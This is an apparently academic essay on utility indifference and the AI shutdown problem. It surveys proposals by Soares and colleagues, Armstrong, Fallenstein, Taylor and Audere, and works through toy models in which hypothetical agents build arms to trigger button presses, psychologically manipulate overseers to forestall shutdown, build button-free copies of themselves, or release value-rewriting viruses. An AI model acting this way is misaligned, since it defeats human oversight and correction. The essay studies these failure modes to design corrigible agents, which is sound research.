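Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for an agent that behaves as if some event could never happen. Their simplest case is a bet on a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent without that certainty will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

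Their Theorem 13 is the equivalence described in the previous section, between disbelieving in an event and receiving a constant reward whenever it happens. It holds for any "unriggable" event, meaning one whose probability, at every point in the agent's history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. To disbelieve in such an event, the agent conditions on its not happening, which means multiplying the probability of each history by the probability that the event did not happen in it and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

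Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it takes for adults, and later it earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Human staff check the ID of 1% of the audience at random and fine the robot 1 for each mistake they find. With so few checks, the robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per person on average. Giving wristbands only to people who look like adults earns it about 0.50.

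The remedy is to count the robot's rewards only for people the staff check, and to give it a constant 0 for everyone else. Because the robot cannot influence whom they check, it behaves as if they will check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

A shutdown button is different because the agent's choices affect the probability of a press. In the two-project example, suppose the agent receives a constant c after a press. It expects 6 + 0.4c from the risky project and 8 from the safe one, so it chooses the risky project only if c is above 5. An agent that disbelieves in the press chooses the risky project whatever the value of c, so the two agents are no longer equivalent and agree only if c is above 5.

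The designer could restore the equivalence by giving the agent utility equal to the conditional value of whichever action it took, which is 10 after the risky project. Utility indifference does this, and the agent then expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. But this also restores the agent's mistaken preference for the risky project.

Even if the agent cannot change how often a press occurs, it may be able to choose when one occurs. Suppose that people would press at random half the time, but that before the coin falls, the agent can build an arm that presses on tails and blocks everyone else on heads. The probability of a press is 0.5 with or without the arm, so the theorem still applies. The agent with the constant reward expects 0.5c + 5 with the arm and 0.5c + 2.5 without it. It builds the arm, and so does the agent that disbelieves in the press.

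### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behavior to the advice of evidential decision theory. Under that theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. Under causal decision theory, only the action's effects count. The theories differ when an action is a symptom of something it doesn't cause. For example, visiting a therapist may be a sign of anxiety, but staying away doesn't prevent anxiety. Soares and colleagues quote Lewis's objection that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

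The comparison fits only in part. An evidential decision theorist who wanted to maximize plain expected U_N would have no reason to build the arm, because building it is not evidence about how a fair coin will land. The agent in the three-step model also already treats its own action causally. Arbital notes that its formulas for utility indifference are, strictly speaking, about what would happen if the agent acted, and that it writes them as ordinary conditioning only for simplicity.

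The agent treats the state of the button as evidence. In Pearl's notation, the conditional value is E[U_N | no press, do(a)], which intervenes on the action but only conditions on the absence of a press. The interventional value is E[U_N | do(no press), do(a)], which intervenes on both. The two values differ only in how they treat the press, so replacing an evidential treatment of the action with a causal one would leave the arm as attractive as before.

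The agent isn't making a mistake by the standard of its corrected utility function either. If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm causes a press, and the correction term then raises the agent's utility to the 10 it would have expected without one. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10 anyway, so the arm guarantees it 10 units of corrected utility without increasing U_N. The designer made the mistake of setting the compensation equal to the U_N of the worlds without a press, however unrepresentative those worlds are.

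### Two descriptions of the same agent

Soares and colleagues describe their agent in both ways. When they introduce the coin example, they write that the agent acts like a U_N-maximizer "conditioning upon the fact that the shutdown button will not be pressed", which matches their algebra. In their closing discussion, however, they write that it acts "as if the shutdown button cannot be pressed". Taken literally, this is the interventional reading, and an agent that followed it would have no reason to build the arm, because it would assume that the arm could not press the button.

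Everyday language makes the same distinction. Once the arm is in place, we can truly say "if nobody presses the button, the coin has landed heads," but not "if nobody could press the button, the coin would land heads." The agent acts on the first statement as though it were the second. In the same closing discussion, Soares and colleagues explain that the agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as a way of preventing the bad luck.

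Carey and Everitt similarly conflate the two readings. Their formula for utility indifference uses the conditional value, but they describe the agent as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur" and as imagining that its first action does not influence the instruction. This description fits an agent that maximizes the interventional value, but an agent that maximizes the conditional value builds the arm precisely because the arm influences when the press occurs.

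Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning about the button might stop the agent from managing the news, but left the details to future work. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor later proposed a rule that puts the press inside do(). Arbital explains that the aim was to cut the press off from its causes, so that the agent would gain nothing by tying it to a misfortune. The cut also prevents the agent from using the press as evidence about anything else, or anything else as evidence about the press. A reader's comment on *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the post that sets out the rule, describes an agent that sees a coin land and then ignores it, although the coin alone determines whether somebody will press the button.

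## Building the impossible press into the agent's objective

An agent that maximizes the interventional value gains nothing from the mechanical arm, so a designer might try to build that value into the agent's objective. If the agent plans with an explicit causal diagram, the designer can do this by editing the diagram. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* gives the example of an AI that has a stop button and must fill a cauldron. The AI can fill the cauldron, break the button and then fill the cauldron, or press the button itself. Once the designer applies do(no press) to the diagram, breaking the button gains the AI nothing, so it just fills the cauldron.

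This works only if some part of the agent's model represents the button and the designer can find that part. An agent that learned its model from data may have no such part. The designer can instead make the real button fail on very rare presses and reward the agent according to what happens on those occasions. The agent then needs only ordinary conditional probabilities.

### A signal that sometimes fails

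Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, later put Armstrong's version of utility indifference into the three-step model. Pushing the button sends the agent a signal, and a random event has a tiny probability of blocking it. The agent should shut down only if somebody pushes the button and the signal arrives, so only that combination counts as a press. Its utility is:

- U_N, if nobody pushes the button or the random event blocks the signal.
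- U_S − E[U_S | push, signal arrives; a1] + E[U_N | push, signal blocked; a1], if somebody pushes the button and the signal arrives.

In *Corrigibility*, the bonus in the correction term is the average U_N of the worlds without a press. Here it is the average U_N of the worlds in which somebody pushed the button and the signal failed. After a push, the agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not the signal arrives:

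E[U; a1] = P(no push; a1) × E[U_N | no push; a1] + P(push; a1) × E[U_N | push, signal blocked; a1]

This is the expected U_N under a distorted probability distribution, q:

q(world; a1) = P(no push; a1) × P(world | no push; a1) + P(push; a1) × P(world | push, signal blocked; a1)

Fallenstein describes q as deleting the probability of the worlds in which the signal arrives and stretching the probability of the worlds with a blocked signal to replace it. Suppose that the agent builds the arm that pushes the button when the coin lands tails, and that one signal in a thousand fails:

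| World | True probability | Conditioning on no signal | Distorted distribution q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no push | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Tails, push, signal blocked | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Tails, push, signal arrives | 0.4995 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected U_N | 5 | 9.99 | 5 |

Building the arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching the coin, so the agent won't give up any U_N to build it. A rare failure is not enough by itself. If the agent merely conditioned on receiving no signal, the arm would look almost as good as before (middle column). The correction has to compare worlds in which somebody pushed the button only with other such worlds.

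The agent also picks the safe project in the previous section's example, because it still gives full weight to the failures that make people push the button. Actions that make a push certain, whose value was undefined in *Corrigibility*, now have a defined value because the signal still fails in some of the worlds that follow them.

Fallenstein could not find a way to rebuild the improbability drive if the random event is independent of everything else, but was not sure that this could be proved impossible. In the three-step model, the impossibility follows from the formula for q. If the signal's failure is independent of the coin and everything else the agent observes, learning that the signal failed changes none of their probabilities. So q gives every combination of a push and other news its true probability, and the probability of heads stays at one half however the agent connects the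 coin to the button. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong at first wrote that a "causal" counterfactual would allow improbability drives, but withdrew the claim after a commenter replied that only the evidential version has this problem.

The error in q is about the signal. The agent plans as if every push will fail to reach it, when nearly every push will succeed, so it accepts bad bets.

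This approach depends on the agent being unable to influence the random event. If it could, it might buy the previous section's lottery ticket, make sure that somebody pushes the button, and build a device that blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. Given a push and a blocked signal, the ticket must have won, so the agent would again value a losing bet at 499,999. This is the same improbability drive, but it now works through the wire instead of the button. A wire that occasionally fails would therefore be a poor choice of random event, because a capable agent could cut or repair it. Armstrong's quantum measurement is meant to be beyond the agent's influence.

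In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he also suggests using the same device on an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The Oracle's answers would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anybody reads them. If the Oracle cares only about the worlds in which the process erases its answer, it has no reason to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

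### The three-sided die

Jessica Taylor's version dispenses with the correction term. It uses a three-sided die, rolled where the agent cannot see it:

- With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes.
- With the same probability ε, a hidden mechanism forces the button down.
- Otherwise neither mechanism acts, and the button works normally.

The agent sees whether the button is down but not how the die landed. Taylor's objective has a fixed weight, which she calls q and which is written w here to keep it apart from the distribution above:

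U = w × [held up] × U_N + (1 − w) × [forced down] × U_S

Each bracket equals 1 if the die landed that way and 0 otherwise, so the worlds in which the button works normally count for nothing. Since the die is independent of everything else, each mechanism has roughly the effect of an intervention on the button, and the expected utility of an action is about:

ε × (w × E[U_N | do(no press); a] + (1 − w) × E[U_S | do(press); a])

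The factor ε multiplies the whole objective, so it doesn't affect the ranking of actions. As w approaches 1, the second term shrinks toward zero and the agent ranks its first actions by their interventional value, as if no press could occur. With equal weights, the objective takes the form that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, and the agent plans for both cases.

The weight w on the U_N term has to stay slightly below 1. Once the button is down, the agent knows that no mechanism held it up, so the U_N term is 0 whatever the agent does next. Only the U_S term remains, and even a small weight on it gives the agent a reason to shut down. If w were 1, every option would be worth 0 after a press, and the agent would have no reason to choose shutdown over anything else.

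Before the press, the agent has no reason to push the button or guard it, because force has no effect on the button in either kind of world that counts. The arm also scores 5 here.

The result of the die roll has to stay hidden from the agent. If the agent found out that neither mechanism was active, which is almost always the case, it would know that all its actions were worth 0 and would no longer prefer any action to another.

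### Forestalling other ways of being stopped

Holding the button up does not stop people from reacting to a button that fails. Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with noticing what follows:

1. The agent ranks its actions mainly by what happens in the worlds where the hidden mechanism holds the button up.
2. In some of those worlds, people decide to shut the agent down and push the button, which doesn't move.
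3. They turn to other means. Taylor's example is bombs, which destroy part of what the agent was working for.
4. The agent foresees this, so it gains by preventing people from using those other means, for instance through psychological manipulation.
5. It has to act before it knows whether the button works, so it manipulates people in the ordinary worlds too.

It takes little to make the agent forestall people. Suppose its work is worth 10, people try to press the button with a probability of 0.2, and they destroy all of the work if the button fails. The agent can prevent this by giving up 1 unit of value, without changing how often people try to press the button. If it leaves people alone, its interventional value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it forestalls them, it keeps work worth 9 whether or not they try to press the button, so it forestalls them.

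| How the agent scores its options | Leave people alone | Forestall other means |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional value | 8 | 9 |
| Conditional value | 10 | 9 |
| Actual value, if a shutdown leaves U_N at 0 | 8 | 7.2 |

The other two rows assume that the button works. An agent that conditions on no press leaves people alone, because anyone who wanted to stop it would have done so with the button, so nobody in the worlds without a press wants to stop it. An agent that maximized its actual value would also leave them alone. It would lose its work to the button in a fifth of the worlds either way, so spending resources to prevent bombs would only reduce what it achieved in the rest. Of the three, only the interventional agent spends those resources, and it does so to protect itself from a sequence of events that almost never happens.

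It would give up as much as 2 units of utility, which is the probability of an attempted press times the value of the work. If the overseers were more watchful and tried to press half the time, it would give up as much as 5. Watchful overseers therefore give the interventional agent more reason to manipulate them, whereas in the previous section they made the conditional agent more reckless with its projects.

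The earlier objection to Armstrong's explosives was that an AI indifferent to one means of stopping it would still resist the others. Taylor's problem is worse because the method itself gives the agent a motive to resist them. Even if people would never resort to bombs while they had a working button, the agent prepares for the case in which the button fails. If the button later breaks for some ordinary reason, the agent may already have blocked people's other ways of stopping it.

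The blocked signal has the same defect, since q replaces every world in which the signal arrives with one in which people push the button and nothing happens. The defect doesn't show up in the three-step model because people cannot act after the agent's observation.

Taylor considers telling people not to use the bombs if the button fails, but finds this brittle and unrealistic. People facing a dead button could not tell whether the die or the agent had disabled it, and if it was the agent, they would need the bombs. She traces the problem to the probability that the agent ignores, nearly all of which belongs to worlds where neither mechanism acts. As a result, the agent has strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions and behavior. She would prefer a form of indifference that doesn't use a causal counterfactual, but did not know whether one exists. Arbital similarly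 suspects that, under the rule Taylor proposed with Chris Olah, the agent may misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability at or near zero.

### Intervening on the wish to press

The trouble with resistance depends on where the designer breaks the chain of causes. People become alarmed, decide to stop the agent and push the button, and the agent then observes the press. Taylor's die breaks the chain between the push and the button, which leaves frustrated people in the imagined world. *Stop button* proposes breaking it earlier, at people's wish to press. Its objective adds two quantities, each computed in a different imagined world:

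U = B, if somebody tries to press + U_N, if nobody tries to press

B measures whether the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute. To compute the first term, the agent simulates the world while continually resetting one variable, the wish to press, to "yes"; for the second, it resets the variable to "no". The post suggests building the agent's world model in two parts, one for physics and one for people's decisions, which exchange information only through people's bodies. The designer could then replace the part for people without changing the physics.

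In the bomb example, nobody in the second imagined world wants to stop the agent, so leaving people alone is worth 10 and forestalling them is worth 9. This depends on what the replacement people are like. If they lose interest in the button but remain alarmed, they may still use the bombs.

The first term gives the agent a reason to keep the button within reach, because in that term somebody is trying to press it and should succeed. If the agent pressed the button itself, it would lower the second term. It would gain nothing by manipulating people, because both terms hold fixed whether they want to press the button.

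The author lists several drawbacks. The agent would build an elaborate system for detecting whether people want to press the button, and would then press it for them in case they tripped on the way. It would want to keep people alive so they could express this wish, possibly in conditions worse than death. Taken literally, "nobody" requires all of humanity to consent to the agent's running. The prospect of shutdown would not encourage good behavior, because the agent never reasons that people would stop it if it did something they disliked.

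A reader objected that the proposal seems to need two incompatible attitudes to wishes that the agent has caused. On Monday, a setback makes shutting down look like the easier way for the agent to score. It considers frightening people into wanting to press the shutdown button, but refrains because a wish counts only if it is imposed by intervention. On Tuesday, it begins to set up a machine that will kill everybody, and people desperately want to shut it down. By the same reasoning, this wish doesn't count because the agent's actions caused it, so the agent can lock the doors and carry on.

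The author replied by describing how the agent would be trained. Designers would run it in two kinds of simulated world, one where people eventually try to stop the agent whatever it does and one where they never do. Frightening people has no effect in either kind, so training never rewards it, which resolves the Monday case. In the Tuesday case, a policy that locks the doors does badly in the worlds where people try to stop the agent. The policy could avoid this only by detecting that nobody had imposed people's wish to stop the agent from outside, and the agent has no special way to detect that. The simulations would also include whatever alarming things the agent does before people turn against it, so it would often meet opposition that seemed to have an ordinary cause and would learn to yield to it.

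This answers the objection as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did in training. The reader doubted that it would. An intelligent agent would notice that physics explains everything in its simulated worlds except people's attitude to the button, and would conclude that something was interfering with them. In the real world, it would find that people's wishes did respond to its behavior, which had never happened before, and its training would not guarantee what it did next.

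A second difficulty was that the agent would want to know early on which kind of world it was in, and an obvious test is to frighten somebody and see whether they reach for the button. The author agreed that the agent would have a reason to find out, but replied that its behavior must never affect the wish to press the button, even when that wish changes over time. The author also admitted underestimating the problem of unfamiliar conditions, but suggested that it might matter less for a stop button, because the agent is supposed to shut down soon after people turn against it.

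The reader restated the idea without reference to training. Suppose the agent is certain that its actions cannot affect how people's desire to shut it down changes over time. Suppose also that its utility is B if that desire ever passes a certain threshold, and U_N otherwise. Such an agent sees no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes or in trying to make them want to shut it down. When it observes that they do want to, it learns that B applies and shuts down, even if its own behavior alarmed them.

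The reader thought this contained the core of a good idea but was uncomfortable that it rests on a falsehood, since people's desires do depend on what the agent does. Someone could win money from the agent by betting on how people will react when it starts to behave in frightening ways. The agent could also still build a copy of itself with no button, press its own button, and leave the copy to pursue U_N. The author regarded the copying problem as a separate one, which would need some limit on the agent's impact on the world.

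A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, extends the approach from one button to richer kinds of control. Designers would reward the agent for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, and train it across many imagined patterns of human behavior. This makes the reader's worry about unfamiliar conditions more serious, because the number of patterns grows exponentially and most of them are unlike anything real people do.

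## Bets on whether the button will be pressed

The agent misjudged the coin and the risky project because each was connected to the button. It makes a simpler error when it bets directly on whether the button will be pressed. The agent knows the true odds, but it bets as though the probability of a press were zero, even when the bet cannot affect whether anybody presses the button.

### One paperclip against a million

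*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which Audere published on the forum LessWrong on May 2, 2023, describes an agent that is offered a bet on whether programmers will press the button. The agent's normal utility function, U_N, counts the paperclips that exist a year from now, long after the programmers have decided. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days before a researcher makes or destroys the paperclips, so the bet cannot influence the programmers.

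Writing p for the probability of a press, the bet changes the actual value by:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000,000

A bet that gains 1 if the button is not pressed and loses 1,000,000 if it is has an expected value of (1 − p) − 1,000,000p, where p is the probability of a press. At p = 0.5 this is −499,999.5, and the bet loses on average whenever p is above 1 in 1,000,001. An agent with the correction term instead uses the value conditional on no press, which leaves out the loss and makes the bet worth exactly +1 at any p. The agent therefore accepts the bet even when a press is almost certain, and would still accept it if the possible loss were a billion.

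The correction term keeps the loss from lowering the agent's utility. Suppose that without the bet the agent expects 10,000,000 paperclips if it keeps running, and that U_S assigns 0 to a clean shutdown. The correction is then 10,000,000. With the bet, the agent expects one more paperclip if it keeps running, so the correction rises to 10,000,001. If the button is pressed, the agent's total utility is also 10,000,001, even though a million paperclips are gone. The programmers cannot fix this by rewriting U_S. If U_S subtracted the lost paperclips, it would assign −1,000,000 to the shutdown, but the correction would grow by a million and the total would still be 10,000,001.

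Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot has the same weakness. It behaves as if the staff will check everybody's ID, so it would bet at any odds that they will check the next person in the queue. Its effective disbelief does no harm as long as nobody offers it such a bet.

### Insurance against a press

The agent makes the reverse error with insurance. Suppose a policy costs one paperclip and pays a million after a press. At p = 0.5, buying it gains 499,999 paperclips on average, and it is worth buying whenever the probability of a press is above one in a million. The agent refuses it because it considers only the worlds without a press, where the policy loses one paperclip.

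The agent would sell such insurance, however. Businesses that depend on its work might pay it a small premium in return for compensation if the programmers shut it down. Every premium raises U_N in the worlds where the button isn't pressed, and claims fall due only in worlds that the agent leaves out of its calculation. It therefore has a reason to sell as many policies as it can, even if nobody could pay the claims. If the programmers are liable for the claims, each policy also makes the button more expensive to press. The agent doesn't sell policies for that purpose, since it gains nothing from making a press less likely, but the programmers could still end up unable to afford to press the button.

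Many ordinary arrangements have the same payoffs as the paperclip bet, such as a supply contract with a small discount and an enormous penalty for stopping early.

Replacing conditioning with intervention leaves all this in place:

| Offer | Conditional value | Interventional value | Actual value at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 without a press, lose 1,000,000 after one | +1 | +1 | −499,999.5 |
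| Pay 1 for insurance that pays 1,000,000 after a press | −1 | −1 | +499,999 |

Intervention made the mechanical arm unappealing by changing how the agent divides probability among the worlds where the button is not pressed. The paperclip bet pays the same in all of those worlds, so this change does not affect its expected value. Intervention and the rule it replaced both give no weight to the worlds where the button is pressed and the bet loses.

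### Betting on the signal

Fallenstein's version with the unreliable signal does better because its distorted distribution q keeps the true probability that somebody pushes the button. If the stake depends on whether anybody pushes the button, and the chance of a push is 0.5, the agent values the paperclip bet at −499,999.5 and declines it. It also buys the insurance.

But whether the agent accepts the bet now depends on the exact terms. Under q, the signal is certain to fail after a push, so the agent expects never to receive it. If the loss depends on the agent receiving the signal, the agent expects to gain one paperclip in every world it considers possible, so it accepts the original bet.

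Fallenstein shows how somebody could exploit this. Suppose that the signal gets through unless a random event with a probability of 1 in 10^100 blocks it. The agent goes to a businessperson whose assets are ten times its own and offers a deal:

1. The agent will make sure that somebody pushes the button.
2. If the random event doesn't block the signal, the agent hands over everything it owns.
3. If the event does block the signal, the businessperson hands over everything they own.

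The businessperson, who has the ordinary view of the odds, accepts the bet, and the agent loses everything. Under q, the agent was certain to gain ten times its assets.

The first step in the deal is important. If nobody pushes, q gives the random event its true probability, and the agent agrees with the businessperson about the odds. With a probability π of a push, an agent with assets A values the deal at:

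π × 10A − (1 − π) × A = (11π − 1) × A

This is positive once π exceeds 1/11, and it keeps rising until a push is certain. The agent therefore has an incentive to cause a push, which the third desideratum forbids. The bet creates this incentive because the agent can profit from its odd view of the signal only if somebody pushes the button.

Making failures more common would bring q closer to the truth. If the signal failed half the time, the agent would overestimate the chance of failure after a push by only a factor of two, but the button would work only half the time. Fallenstein also considered a variant that avoids conditioning on events of probability zero, and concluded that the agent would still want the same deal.

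### Betting on what people intend

The three-sided die in Taylor's version leads to another bad bet. Her agent counts only the worlds in which a hidden mechanism sets the button, so it acts as if people's intention to press the button were no evidence that it will be pressed. Taylor points out that the agent will accept bets that make sense only if this were true, for instance from a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs.

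For example, suppose the two mechanisms have equal weight, people try to press the button half the time, and money is worth the same under U_N and U_S. Somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button's position doesn't match people's intentions (they push and it stays up, or they leave it alone and it goes down) and loses 1 if it does. In the worlds that count, there is a mismatch half the time, so the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1. In reality, the button's position almost always matches people's intentions, so the agent almost always loses 1.

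If the weight on U_N is close to 1, the agent bets that nothing will happen however hard people push the button, much as Fallenstein's agent does.

### Two conditions that conflict

Each repair has stopped the agent from making bad bets about one thing but left it making bad bets about another. Fallenstein suspected that any agent whose effective probabilities differ from the true ones will accept clearly bad bets. Audere proves a related result, that no agent can both bet well and be indifferent to a button press in every situation unless its preferences are circular.

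The author is probably Maximilian Snyder. AI Alignment Awards, a contest for work on corrigibility and goal misgeneralization, published the same summary under Snyder's name and awarded the entry $11,000.

The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event that the designer wants it to be indifferent to. For a shutdown button, U is U_N and the event is a press. The two conditions are:

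- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same probability of a press, and one has a higher expected U_N, the agent prefers that one.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also a higher expected U_N given no press, the agent prefers it.

A "pure" bet, such as the paperclip bet, doesn't change the probability of the event. The second condition reflects the idea that the agent should be unwilling to give up any U_N to change the probability of a press. Audere calls this condition weak because it is necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

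### The courier between Northland and Southland

Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. To place a bet, it must send a courier with a letter to someone in one of the two countries. The courier charges a small hazard fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent advocate of peace and will urge the king of whichever country he visits to surrender, which makes that country likely to lose.

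The agent has four actions. In each label, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
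| SN: visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing, and the hazard fee is 0.1. The conditions then require four preferences:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN. Northland's chance of winning is 0.1 either way, and NS has the higher expected utility, 0.8 against 0.1. (Sane pure bets.)
2. The agent prefers SS to NS. SS is better if Northland wins, 0.0 against −0.1, and better if Southland wins, 1.0 against 0.9. (Weak indifference.)
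3. The agent prefers SN to SS. Northland's chance is 0.9 either way, and SN has the higher expected utility, 0.8 against 0.1. (Sane pure bets.)
4. The agent prefers NN to SN. NN is better if Northland wins, 1.0 against 0.9, and better if Southland wins, 0.0 against −0.1. (Weak indifference.)

So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whichever action it chooses, it would prefer another. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the utility of NN would have to be greater than itself.

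The problem is the rate at which the agent trades a gain in one outcome against a loss in the other. A sane bettor has to base this rate on the true odds, which depend on where the courier goes. If he goes to Northland, the bettor should value a unit of utility if Southland wins nine times as much as a unit if Northland wins, and the ratio is reversed if he goes to Southland. But an agent that is indifferent to who wins can't let its own influence on the war change the rate.

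Suppose the agent always gives the Northland column a weight w and the Southland column 1 − w. NN then scores w and NS scores 0.9 − w, so the agent bets sanely on a visit to Northland only if w is below 0.45. SS scores 1 − w and SN scores w − 0.1, so it bets sanely on a visit to Southland only if w is above 0.55, and no weight satisfies both conditions.

Audere notes that one can set the same trap for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values. The figures in the table are averages, so gambles between a better outcome and a worse one can produce rescaled versions of them, provided that both outcomes remain possible whichever way the event turns out. The claim is that no rule for choosing can satisfy both conditions in every problem an agent might meet, even if the agent never meets one like the courier's.

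### What the proof means for the button

A reader's comment under Audere's post maps the story onto the shutdown problem. A victory for Northland stands for no shutdown, and a victory for Southland for shutdown. A courier sent to Northland stands for behavior that looks dangerous and will probably make people press the button, and one sent to Southland stands for behavior that looks safe. A bet on Northland is a costly long-term project, such as building factories that somebody would have to wind down after a shutdown. A bet on Southland is cautious work that people can interrupt without loss. The hazard fee is the extra effort of looking dangerous while doing interruptible work, or of reassuring people about the factories.

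Audere derives the weak indifference condition from one way of formalizing the second and third desiderata, which rule out incentives to prevent or cause a press. Suppose an agent prefers an action that gives less U_N than an alternative, both when the button is pressed and when it isn't. Audere compares this to giving up U_N up front for a preferred probability of shutdown. An agent that prefers NS to SS gives up 0.1 to look dangerous, because it has bet on a press. An agent that prefers SN to NN gives up 0.1 to look safe, because it has bet on being left running.

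Sane pure bets is one way to formalize the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximize U_N. If two actions make a button press equally likely, the choice between them seems unrelated to shutdown, so an agent that takes the one with lower expected U_N seems to violate this desideratum.

But "otherwise maximize U_N" can also mean maximizing the conditional value, and an agent that does so satisfies weak indifference. An action that gives more U_N than another both with and without a press gives more without one, which is all the agent considers. So the five desiderata contradict one another only on some readings. The proof rules out combining this kind of indifference with actual value as the standard of usefulness, even if the agent applies that standard only to choices that don't change the probability of a press.

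Nate Soares, who judged the contest entry, expected the result to be a useful tool for asking which condition a given proposal gives up and why. Applied to the rules for ranking first actions, the courier problem gives these answers:

| What the agent maximizes | NN | NS | SS | SN | Sane pure bets | Weak indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Satisfies | Violates |
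| Conditional value | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | Violates | Satisfies |
| Fixed weights of one half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Violates | Satisfies |
| Interventional value | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | Violates | Violates in other problems |

The agent with the correction term chooses NN. It starts the long project and looks dangerous while doing so. The button has a 90% chance of being pressed, and the actual value of this choice is 0.1.

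The last row relies on the previous section's bomb example, in which the interventional agent gives up 1 unit to stop people from resorting to bombs. This choice violates sane pure bets because it lowers the actual value from 8 to 7.2 without changing the chance that the button is pressed. It also leaves the agent with 9 instead of 10 if nobody presses the button. If the agent also ends up with even slightly less U_N when the button is pressed, the choice violates weak indifference too.

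Audere suggests looking for agents that violate one or both conditions in clear and limited ways, so that the behavior stays safe or the loss stays within known bounds. The conditional value fails this test because there is no limit to what the agent will stake. Fixed weights do somewhat better. An agent that gives the no-press case a weight of 0.99 will never risk more than 99 units of U_N after a press for a gain of 1 unit without one, whatever the true odds. It therefore declines the paperclip bet, and sometimes good bets too. But it again cares about U_N after a press, and fixed weights do not stop it from using the button as an improbability drive.

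### Whether the agent should bet sanely

Another reader proposed dropping the symmetry between the two outcomes by giving the agent an "on switch". Between two actions that make the switch equally likely to be on, the agent would prefer the one with more U given that the switch is on. This change removes the circle. If only a Northland victory counts, the agent sends a Northland bet to Northland and keeps to it, because betting on Southland would not improve anything it cares about.

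This amounts to ranking such actions by the conditional value, and Audere replied that the agent would then bet at arbitrarily poor odds that the switch will be on. The reader accepted this but doubted that it was a fault, and objected to an AI that plans how to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. Audere answered that the two conditions weren't meant to be a final account of corrigibility, but that the reader's AI would stake a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button.

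Both views have merit. Suppose an agent can secretly build a copy of itself that will keep pursuing U_N after a press, and building it doesn't change the probability of a press. If the copy raises expected U_N, the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to build it, even though the fourth desideratum forbids subagents that ignore shutdown commands. On the other hand, the million dollars may belong to somebody else, and losing it doesn't make the shutdown safer. The condition doesn't distinguish between these cases because it uses U_N to value everything, even after a press.

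A designer could try to separate them by using U_S instead to value outcomes after a press, and writing U_S so that it penalizes both hidden copies and reckless losses. The agent would then have no reason to build the copy. But the proof also applies to this joint utility function if U_S ranks some shutdowns above others. The four preferences still form a circle with U_N in the Northland column and U_S in the Southland column.

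The reader who translated the story into shutdown terms raised a different objection. Consider an AI that uses nanomedicine to make people more intelligent. Its U_N adds up everyone's intelligence gains and gives earlier gains more weight. The AI could run sensible studies, look for side effects, and extend the treatment once people were satisfied. Or it could release a virus that raises intelligence but also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. Suppose the chance that the button is pressed is about zero either way. The virus works sooner because it bypasses people's worries, so it has the higher expected U_N. The sane pure bets condition therefore requires the AI to release it.

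The example shows that a choice can be relevant to shutdown even if every option gives the same probability that the button is pressed. Nobody presses it in either case, but after the studies people have no reason to, while after the virus the AI has removed their ability to want to. The reader saw this as a reason to reject the condition.

Dropping the condition wouldn't save these people. When a press is almost impossible under both plans, the conditional and actual values are nearly equal, so an agent with the correction term also releases the virus. The fault lies at least partly in U_N, which gives no value to people's consent.

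As a remedy, the reader suggested a weighted version of Carey and Everitt's causal indifference, with one term for U_N and one for U_S. The AI would then have no reason to rewrite people's values to influence the button, because the button would no longer depend on what they want. The U_N term would still favor a fast virus over slow studies, and the AI might rewrite people's values anyway to keep them from stopping it in some other way.

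### Whether the agent should be indifferent

Other readers questioned the second condition. One thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to, rather than be indifferent to shutdown. Someone replied that being able to make an agent indifferent to something would still help in building a corrigible agent. Someone also warned that an agent that wants to keep running, but also wants to shut down if its users want it to, has an incentive to influence what they want. It could do this by being helpful or by making them believe that it is.

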